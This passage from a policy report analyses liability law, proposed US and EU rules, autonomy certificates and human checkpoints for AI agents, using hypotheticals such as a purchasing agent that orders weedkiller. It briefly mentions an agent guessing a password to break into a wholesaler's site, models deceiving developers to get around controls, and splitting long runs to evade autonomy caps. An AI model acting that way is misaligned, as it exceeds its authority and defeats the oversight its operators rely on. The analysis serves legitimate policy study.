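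| Family photographs that an agent deletes from a home computer | Yes |
| The nursery's dead stock | No, because its use is exclusively professional |
| A business's customer records that an agent corrupts | No, because the data have a professional use |
| The café's lost trade | No, because the café suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data |

The software company would pay as the agent's manufacturer, even if it had been careful. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the model's developer would also be liable, and the neighbour could claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

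A company that combines components from five suppliers into an agent is liable for damage from a defect in any of them, so splitting the agent up this way would not weaken a claimant's case. That company may agree by contract not to recover its costs from a small business that supplied defective software. This could make it slightly easier for small firms to sell components for modular systems.

The landscaper is not liable under the Directive just for using an agent it bought, although the neighbour can still sue it for negligence. The landscaper could count as a manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use. The same may be true of customers who build agents on workflow platforms.

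A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The neighbour still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the software company must disclose relevant evidence on request, such as the agent's log from that evening. If it does not, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, and buying weedkiller instead of fertilizer might qualify. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

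The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage in question. Article 14 of the AI Act could count as such a rule, so if an injured person shows that nobody could effectively oversee a high-risk agent, the provider may have to prove that the agent was not defective. The purchasing agent is not high-risk, so the neighbour could not use Article 14.

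The software company has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may become important for agents whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully explain. The company generally cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if a software update within its control caused the defect.

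The office manager's approval would not reduce what the software company owes the neighbour. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the manager is a third party in her claim. The software company could still try to recover part of the money from the landscaper under national law. Approval matters more when the injured person gave it. If a homeowner's personal agent asks whether to buy the weedkiller and the homeowner carelessly agrees, a court may reduce or refuse compensation for the homeowner's own dead trees. A checkpoint can therefore protect the manufacturer much more against claims from its user than against claims from a bystander.

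The nursery has to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease fault-based claims, including some that product liability does not cover. Under it, if the nursery had shown that a company breached its duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the agent's wrong order. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October.

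The preamble to that proposal excluded cases in which a person assessed an AI system's advice and then acted on it, because a claimant could trace the harm to a human act in the usual way. The nursery might therefore have lost the presumption if the office manager had made a genuine decision, while a purchase that the agent made alone could have qualified. The main purpose of the exclusion was to leave ordinary cases to existing law, but the proposal would also have given companies some reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

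### Agency law and the purchase

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another, and lawyers use it as an analogy for AI agents. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it is not a person or a company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate, and describes two traditional tests that could help them. Actual authority comes from what the principal, here the landscaper, permits, and apparent authority from what the principal leads the other party to believe. The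 landscaper gave its agent permission to buy fertilizer, not weedkiller. But it also gave the agent a company account and a credit card, so the seller could reasonably believe the order was genuine, and the landscaper would probably have to pay.

In this dispute, the office manager's approval would increase the landscaper's exposure to liability, because the landscaper could no longer argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. Limiting what the agent may do could help the landscaper more, provided the seller knows about the limit. If the landscaper's account shows sellers that the agent may buy only listed products, a seller that accepts an order for anything else has a weaker claim to payment.

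A checkpoint, such as a confirmation screen, can protect a seller who uses an automated system. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with such a system can sometimes cancel the purchase if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen removes this ground for cancellation, so the buyer remains responsible for the mistake.

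Agency law could also affect the neighbour's claim. An employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the landscaper would have to pay when its agent made a mistake that would count as negligent in a human buyer, whether or not anyone had approved the order. Courts have not settled whether the rule extends to AI agents. The comparison is awkward because the rule normally requires a wrong by a legal person, which an AI agent is not.

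### When the defendant blames the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 of 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An airline had already tried a similar argument about its chatbot in Canada, without success.

The bill does not create strict liability. As Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The software company could not argue that the agent chose the weedkiller by itself, but it could argue that it had no reason to foresee the substitution, or that the crew should have read the label. If an agent does something unprecedented, the foreseeability defence may therefore protect the company much as the forbidden argument would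 have.

Baker Botts advises companies to keep evidence of human oversight in high-stakes decisions, along with test results and monitoring logs. A record showing that the manager compared the label with the request would help the landscaper prove reasonable care. If the agent had mistakenly described the product as fertilizer, the record could also help show that the software company was at fault. A log showing 300 approvals in ten minutes might weaken the landscaper's case. A Texas law that took effect the same day is narrower and concentrates on intentional misconduct.

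British regulators also rely mainly on existing law. On 30 October 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint statement on personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains that the statement covers how existing law and regulation apply to these agents and what the regulators are already doing. In a joint letter to ministers dated 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

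The statement concerns agents that act for individuals, so it would be more relevant if a homeowner's personal agent had bought the weedkiller. It does not give the neighbour a new right to compensation. She would have to rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines products as goods or electricity and so may not cover software sold on its own. Approval may matter more for the payment. Under UK payment rules, banks generally have to refund payments the customer did not authorize. A homeowner who approved the purchase would struggle to get a refund, while one whose agent paid without consent might have a stronger case. The checkpoint could thus move the loss from the bank to the person who approved the purchase.

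### Whether current law reaches rogue agents

The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules for AI companies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that President Trump and other Republicans are urging restraint on regulation so that the United States can compete with China. At the White House in September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A presidential order in June had directed the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the criminal use of agents to obtain data.

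Some lawyers agree that existing law can assign much of the liability for what agents do. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, makes this argument for consumer-protection and product-liability law in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state liability law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil claims. Ohm also saw a serious gap in hacking law, which often requires proof of intent and was written with human perpetrators in mind.

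The gap would appear if the purchasing agent could not log in to a wholesaler's website, guessed an employee's password and corrupted the wholesaler's records while placing its order. Because nobody at the landscaper or the software company intended a break-in, a prosecutor might be unable to prove a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The wholesaler could still sue for negligence, but it would face the defences based on foreseeability and purely economic loss.

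The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would amend that law. Operators and developers of agents would both face criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy says executives could go to prison.

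The developer's test is easier to prove than the "reckless design" that Hawley had described two days earlier, because a developer could be liable for what it should have known. The software company would have a reason to add a checkpoint before the agent tries a new password, which could count as a reasonable safeguard. The landscaper has less reason to want a checkpoint because its liability depends on what it knew, and a manager who reads the agent's requests and approves the login could help a prosecutor prove that knowledge. A company that never looks at the log may be harder to convict, although courts do not usually excuse people who deliberately avoid learning the truth.

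### Bills that would charge the developer

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems across the United States. It would classify them as products (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), so the neighbour would no longer have to argue about whether software is one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists four kinds of claim against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could all sue.

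Part of the bill still bases liability on fault. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that developers would be liable for harm caused by their failure to use reasonable care, and that harm would include emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. The EU's Directive is narrower and covers psychological harm only if it is a medically recognized condition.

The software company would be the main defendant. A company that uses an agent would be liable in some cases, such as when it substantially modifies the system. The office manager's click would not be a modification, so it would not make the landscaper liable under the bill, although the neighbour could still sue for ordinary negligence. A checkpoint would be evidence that the software company's design was reasonable, as it is under existing US product law.

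Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The neighbour is a third party because she never used the agent or accepted its terms of service, so developers would probably have to pay more of the cost of her trees. How much the manager's approval helped the developers would depend on whether they could still use a customer's carelessness to reduce what they owe.

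### A professional between the model and the client

The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead reduce AI developers' liability. Under the bill, a developer would be immune from civil claims over its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known limits, give professionals clear documentation, and keep both up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

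The landscaper is probably not a learned professional, but a licensed landscape architect might be. If an architect had used the agent to buy materials for a client's garden, the client could sue the architect for malpractice but not the developer for the agent's error. The neighbour might also be able to sue only the architect.

The RISE Act would reward developers more directly than the other bills for having a person between the AI and the outcome. The architect would become legally responsible for mistakes that may be hard to detect, and so would have a reason to check the agent's work or buy insurance. Once the developer had met its disclosure duties, it would have less reason to make that checking easy. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

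The immunity also does not depend on how long the agent works alone. The developer would still be immune if an architect let the agent run for a day and reviewed the result in five minutes.

### Strict liability for the most autonomous systems

Some researchers and campaigners want developers to pay for harm even when they were careful. Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule, called strict liability, for AI developers. LawAI recommends it for developers and some deployers in cases of attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The purchasing agent's mistake involves neither, so the neighbour would still have an ordinary claim under LawAI's rule.

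The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for strict liability. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, made a detailed case for such a regime in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would treat building and running an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that US law already applies to blasting with explosives. Everyone responsible for the system would be strictly liable for the harm it did, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

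Aguirre would keep ordinary fault-based liability for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. A passive system has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. If the purchasing agent was general and capable enough to fall under the strict rule, the neighbour could claim from the software company, the model's developer or the landscaper without proving that any of them had been careless. The neighbour would have to prove negligence if the landscaper had instead used a component that only compared prices.

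This proposal would favour modular deployment more directly than the other rules, because a company could reduce its liability by using narrow components. A checkpoint would reduce liability only if it made the whole system passive. If the agent still planned and carried out most of the work, the manager's approval would not reduce what the neighbour could recover. Companies would also have an incentive to describe a unified agent as a set of narrow parts, so courts would have to decide when components joined by software amount to one autonomous system. The same problem arises under the AI Act.

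## Proposals to license, grade or ban autonomy

Researchers, advocacy groups and members of the US Congress have also proposed rules that would apply before an agent causes any harm, such as requiring a certificate before an agent can run or banning the most capable systems. The researchers and advocacy groups mostly want to limit how agents work, while the bills in Congress mostly regulate the underlying AI models. Under such bills, a company could still let an agent built on an approved model work alone for as long as it liked.

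Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to arrange repairs in 3,000 rented flats. The agent reads tenants' messages, books contractors and pays their invoices. A manager has to approve any booking above $500.

### Certificates for individual agents

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that would set the maximum autonomy level for one agent, with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. A third party would issue it. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a for-profit company. A for-profit certifier would have some reason to be lenient, because developers could switch to another certifier.

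To get the repairs agent certified at level 4, where the user mainly approves consequential actions, its developer would submit a working copy for private testing. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at level 4 and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which argue in the same way that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifier would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a changed agent or a better argument.

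Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation", which sets an agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first works without help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches that rate. If it falls short, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent reaches the rate.

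If the threshold is 90%, the repairs agent is level 4 because it arranges 82 of 100 repairs correctly by itself and 93 when a person can reject its bookings. With a better model it might get 92 right by itself and become level 5, even though its developer had not reduced the user's role. The test therefore partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. A legal limit would also need a simpler check of whether the agent stops when an action requires approval and nobody answers.

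A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment could void the certificate. The developer would have to apply again if it connected the repairs agent to a new payment system, for instance, though the certifier could handle minor updates faster. Other companies' agents could also read the certificate. A plumber's scheduling agent could use it to check whether a person is likely to be available to answer a question. But the certificate would be a licence only if the law barred companies from running an agent without it.

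### Registration and professional approval

The Center for AI Policy proposed its Autonomy Passport in May 2025. Companies would have to register agents with advanced capabilities in a federal system before releasing them. The register would list what each agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it for safety, and whom to contact in an emergency. The proposal sets no maximum level of autonomy. The repairs agent would probably need a passport because it pays invoices, and many ordinary coding agents would need one because they run code.

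The same report recommends two more direct restrictions on agents. Under the first, highly capable agents could take only pre-approved actions, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could quickly suspend a deployment that caused problems. Under the second, a qualified professional, such as a physician, compliance officer or grid engineer, would have to review and approve any action that could endanger life, move a large sum or alter critical infrastructure.

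The Center for AI Policy's rule bases its human checkpoint on the consequences of an action. The EU AI Act's oversight duties depend instead on the purpose of the system, so they would probably not cover the repairs agent at all. Under the Center's rule, the agent could work alone for weeks, sending people to fix dripping taps without asking, but it might need an engineer's approval to shut off a building's gas in January.

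### Grading autonomy to assign liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the Berlin technology-policy think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy that courts and insurers would use to help decide who pays for harm. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user would be mostly liable. Responsibility would start to move toward the developer at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, so the developer would bear more of the liability. The scheme is modelled on British law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility away from the person in the car once the vehicle drives itself.

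Interface's levels depend on how much supervision the agent has, how general its tasks are and which outside tools it can reach. A court would look at who decides when the repairs agent acts, who decides how it does the work, and whether it can use the whole web or only the company's booking system. This gives developers a reason to build narrow components as well as checkpoints. Some systems would be hard to grade. For example, a component that only compares plumbers' prices has the narrow task of a low level, but if it runs all day with nobody watching, it also has the lack of supervision of a high level.

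Interface expects clearer liability to encourage developers to add approval steps, live monitoring, decision records and emergency overrides. But its classification would give the property company a reason to buy a level 5 agent instead of a level 2 agent, since the company would get more work done and probably bear less of the liability. If the developer could recover its higher expected costs by raising the price, the classification would make autonomy more expensive without necessarily limiting it. If customers refused to pay more, the developer might add an approval button mainly to have the agent graded at a lower level. Interface's principle that liability should follow real control would help, because a court could disregard a button that gave the manager no practical chance to intervene.

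### The argument against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a more categorical case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They grade agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between fixed branches, then which tools to use, and then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

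This scale tracks the difference between modular deployment and a unified agent more closely than the five user roles do. In a modular pipeline, fixed software decides what happens next, so the AI components stay near the bottom of the scale whether or not a person supervises them. A law that let models choose tools but not decide when a task was finished would rule out most unified long-horizon agents, whereas a cap on Feng and colleagues' scale would allow them as long as a person approved the important actions.

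Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. An agent that can write its own code may take actions its developer never considered, and a mistake about safety can also harm privacy and security. Agents that leave people some control can still provide many of the benefits, such as saved time. As a warning, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that about 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People found the error by comparing several warning systems.

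The missile case shows that human checking can prevent a disaster, but not how often it does. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may usually exceed its benefits, but they describe two situations that could justify one: work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors, and a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent can't affect the outside world. The second may not conflict with the position of Mitchell and colleagues, whose main concern is code that runs beyond human constraints. The disagreement is harder to resolve for agents that work on real systems and make fewer mistakes than the people who would check them.

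### What the bills in Congress would limit

In early December 2026, members of Congress were discussing three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The bills, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

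The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

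That power comes closer to limiting autonomy than anything else in the three bills. It would affect agents that do research inside an AI company, where they might help to build their own successors. The repairs agent would lose access to a model that the government blocked, but the property company could otherwise stop requiring the manager's approval. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not have applied until June 2028 even if Congress had passed the draft on the day of its release.

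The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing advanced models. Outside verification organizations would test the models. The Act's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had called for independent monitors at AI companies three months earlier (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies more on disclosure and audits. The July version would require developers to report "critical safety incidents". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines these to include loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A repairs agent that broke out of its permitted systems might lead to such a report, but one that repeatedly booked the wrong contractor would not.

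The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would limit capability. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalize AI that people already use. If so, the bill could affect deployed agents more than its title suggests. But legality would depend on a system's traits, so the manager's approval would not affect whether the repairs agent was legal unless it removed one of those traits.

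Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which deals directly with deployed agents, would require a user's authorization to be revocable and limited to stated actions or purposes. A landlord could authorize the repairs agent to book plumbers but not to renegotiate leases, and could withdraw that permission at any time. This would limit what the agent may do, though the landlord could still choose a broad scope and never check on the agent again.

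The AI AGENT Act would also require large online platforms to admit agents. An agent that can use more websites can complete longer tasks without handing work back to its user. The bill could therefore increase the use of unified agents, even though it would also give users more control over what those agents may do.

| Bill | What it would mainly limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
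| SAFE AI Act | Release of frontier models, the pace of development and the automation of AI research | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Release of models found dangerous; otherwise disclosure and audits | July version introduced in the House as H.R. 9925; Trahan has since revised it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Introduced in September; not law |
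| AI AGENT Act | The scope of an agent's authority | Proposed; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing directly; requires a way to slow or stop a system | Introduced in the House on 23 July |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Even a level 5 agent could meet this requirement, because it has an off switch. Representative Ro Khanna has planned another bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). That bill also concerns how companies develop AI.

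Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. AI companies are also offering lawmakers their own drafts. In October, Politico published one that Anthropic had circulated. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

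### Settings and shared models

Assigning an agent a legal autonomy level assumes that it has only one. The property company could raise the manager's approval threshold from $500 to $50,000 in a few seconds. The product and its certificate would stay the same, but the agent would almost never ask the manager for approval. Feng and colleagues' level 4 example lets the user choose which actions require approval, so a level 4 agent can come close to level 5 through its settings alone.

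Supporters of certificates can answer that the certificate states a maximum. The certifier could test the agent in its most permissive configuration and refuse level 4 unless some approvals were impossible to switch off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a more flexible certificate that applies to a single running copy of an agent. The certificate could state which tools that copy can use and how much autonomy it is allowed, and the issuer could revoke it. The property company's copy might then be allowed level 3 and a larger landlord's copy level 4. Per-copy certificates would make it harder to change settings unnoticed, but somebody would have to check them.

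The same language model can suggest a polite reply to a tenant, return one fraud score or run the repairs agent for a week. A regulator that licenses models, as under the MONITOR Act, must attach conditions to the licence if it wants to allow the first two uses but not the third. Otherwise, it has to allow even the model's most autonomous use or deny the model to everyone.

Certificates avoid this by applying to the whole agent. The model's developer could also help enforce them when customers use the model on its servers, because it can see their requests and could refuse to support long sequences of actions by customers without a certificate. But it would have to monitor customers' work more closely than many of them would like, and it would lose sales to any competitor that didn't do the same.

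### Long tasks made from short ones

Suppose a law forbids agents to run for more than an hour without human involvement. The property company could have its agent write notes after 59 minutes and stop, then use a timer to start a new run that reads the notes and carries on. After a day the company would have the work of a single long-running agent, although no run had broken the limit. Spending limits have the same weakness. An agent allowed to pay only $500 at a time could buy a $6,000 boiler in 12 instalments.

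Lawmakers could count linked runs or payments together. The European Commission's draft guidelines already treat several AI systems as one when they jointly shape a decision. Similarly, US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime for a customer to split a deposit to avoid the report.

The banking rule depends on the customer's purpose. A similar test would be hard to apply here because developers often have good reasons to split up a task. Short runs are easier to test and to restart after an error. A rule that instead added together all connected tasks would treat a pipeline of narrow components as one long task, so the pipeline would lose the advantage that the time limit was meant to give it.

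A better rule might limit what one run can pass to the next. Free-form notes let an agent carry a plan forward, including one its owner would not approve. A fixed form with a job number, an amount and a status carries much less. This is one of the controls Drexler describes for components. An inspector could check the form without understanding the model. However, the agent could not record that a tenant is deaf and can't answer the phone unless the form had a field for it.

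### Agents assembled from open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. A property company, for example, could turn such a model into an agent with a fairly short program that sends the model a task, carries out the action it returns and reports the result back. The company would then be the only agent developer that could apply for a certificate, and there would be no outside server on which anyone could monitor the agent.

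Bills that regulate large developers would mostly miss a landlord that builds its own agent. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The landlord would fall far below both thresholds. A licensing requirement for model releases could stop a future release by a developer within the country's jurisdiction, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Poor information would also make enforcement harder. AI Frontiers notes that, until recently, the public had no reliable information even on which organizations were building agents and in which domains they were being deployed.

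One reply is to regulate the deployer. The property company has a registered address, staff and a bank account, and a law could require it to certify any agent it runs, wherever the model came from. Inspectors could not visit every landlord, but most landlords file accounts even though inspectors do not check them all.

Another reply is to rely on the businesses that agents have to deal with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes identifiers for individual agents and ways to bind an agent's actions to a real person or company. A bank could refuse to take payment instructions from an agent without a valid certificate. The repairs agent would be of little use if it couldn't pay anyone, even if its model ran on the landlord's own computer. If Congress required platforms to admit agents, it would matter a great deal whether they could still insist on a certificate. These checks would not affect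 an agent that works only within a company's own systems, such as one that rewrites the company's software.

Neither reply would stop a criminal who runs an uncertified agent and disguises it as a person using a browser. This is a serious gap in protection against deliberate misuse. It matters less if the aim is to keep modular deployment common, because that depends mainly on what ordinary companies buy, and those companies have contracts, auditors and insurers.

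### The dispute over state laws

Congress must also decide whether states may go further than federal law. A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. AI companies have sought preemption partly because different state rules could be expensive to follow. If one state required approval for an agent's payments above $500 and another set the limit at $2,000, a developer selling nationwide would have to offer two versions or apply the stricter rule everywhere.

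In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preempting state laws then began to offer federal rules in exchange. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would have Congress copy recent and pending state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states.

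In the same week, Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. According to LawAI, Trahan agreed after seeing the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that its July version narrowed preemption to three functions.

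In September, opponents asked the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it, in a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By December, none of the three main frontier bills preempted stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Preemption could return in negotiations because the White House is sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios reported in its article on the June draft, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

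The California and New York laws in this dispute mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Preempting them would not remove a cap on autonomy, but a broad preemption clause could prevent a state from adopting one. If Congress instead preempted only laws on how companies develop AI, a state might still be able to require the property company's manager to approve large payments, but it might not be able to require the agent's developer to build in the approval step.

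### Whether caps would cost more than they save

Critics of caps argue that the delays and paperwork would cost more than the harm the caps prevented. Suppose a pipe bursts at 2 a.m. and the repairs agent finds an emergency plumber for $900, but its limit is $500 and the manager is asleep. If the limit prevents one mistaken $900 booking a month, it saves $10,800 a year. If it also delays two burst-pipe repairs a year, and each delay adds $8,000 of water damage, it costs $16,000, not counting the manager's time. An exception for emergencies would help, but the agent would then decide what counts as an emergency.

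A company that runs 200 agents and changes each one's tools every month could need 2,400 certification renewals a year. A large software company can employ people to handle them, but a small competitor may not be able to, so established firms would have a reason to lobby for requirements that only they could afford. Regulators may also be too slow. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, and AI developers can release several new models in that time.

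A more basic objection, from cybersecurity, is that a cap on autonomy would slow only defenders. An agent that repairs software flaws within minutes is useful because attackers also work quickly, and attackers would ignore a law that required agents to wait for approval.

The Center for AI Policy proposes applying the strictest rules only where autonomy creates the highest risk and leaving low-risk uses alone. If the repairs agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 20 of them could endanger someone or move a large sum, a professional has 20 requests to read. If every action needed approval, there would be 10,000 requests, and few people would read them carefully. Supporters of binding rules also point out that some harms are too large for anyone to compensate, so a comparison based on ordinary mistakes leaves out much of the rules' benefit.

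A checkpoint for a few dangerous actions is therefore much easier to justify than a general limit on hours or autonomy levels. But it would do less to preserve modular deployment, because a unified agent could handle the other 9,980 actions without stopping.

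## Whether liability would make firms keep a person in the loop

Where no law requires a human checkpoint, a company will pay for one only if it expects to save more than it spends. Liability can change this decision because it makes the company pay for some of the harm that a checkpoint would prevent.

Suppose a company remotely manages cold rooms for restaurants. It uses an AI agent to change the temperature settings after deliveries and alarms, about 100,000 times a year. When the agent gets a setting wrong, food spoils. The company has to decide whether a technician should approve each change.

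### When a checkpoint pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the agent makes an error on one task, and *H* the harm an error causes. The company bears only a share *s* of that harm, because its contracts may limit what it owes and some restaurants never claim. Without a checkpoint, each task costs the company *s* × *p* × *H* on average. A technician's check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, so with the check each task costs *c* + *s* × *p* × *H* × (1 − *d*). The company therefore saves money by keeping the check when

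*s* × *p* × *H* × *d* > *c*

Suppose the agent makes one error in every 500 changes and each error spoils €3,000 of food. The expected harm is €6 per change. A technician who reviews every change and catches 60% of the errors prevents €3.60 of that harm. Each review takes about three minutes and costs €2. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it keeps the check because it saves a net €1.60 per change.

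If the company bears only 30% of the harm, the check saves it €1.08 but costs €2, so the company drops the check. That decision is not sensible, because the restaurants lose €3.60 of food so that the company can save €2. The company also drops the check under full liability if a better agent makes only one error in 5,000 changes, because the check then saves only €0.36. In that case dropping it is sensible, since the technician would cost more than the food he saved.

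| Situation | Harm prevented per task | Company's saving | Worth €2 to society? | Does the company keep the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, one error in 500 | €3.60 | €3.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% liability, one error in 500 | €3.60 | €1.08 | Yes | No |
| Full liability, one error in 5,000 | €0.36 | €0.36 | No | No |
| €50 billion blackout, company worth €1 billion | €3.00 | €0.06 | Yes | No |

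All these numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. With one error in 500, the company keeps the check only if it bears at least 56% of the harm. If the technician caught 30% of errors instead of 60%, the company would drop the check even under full liability.

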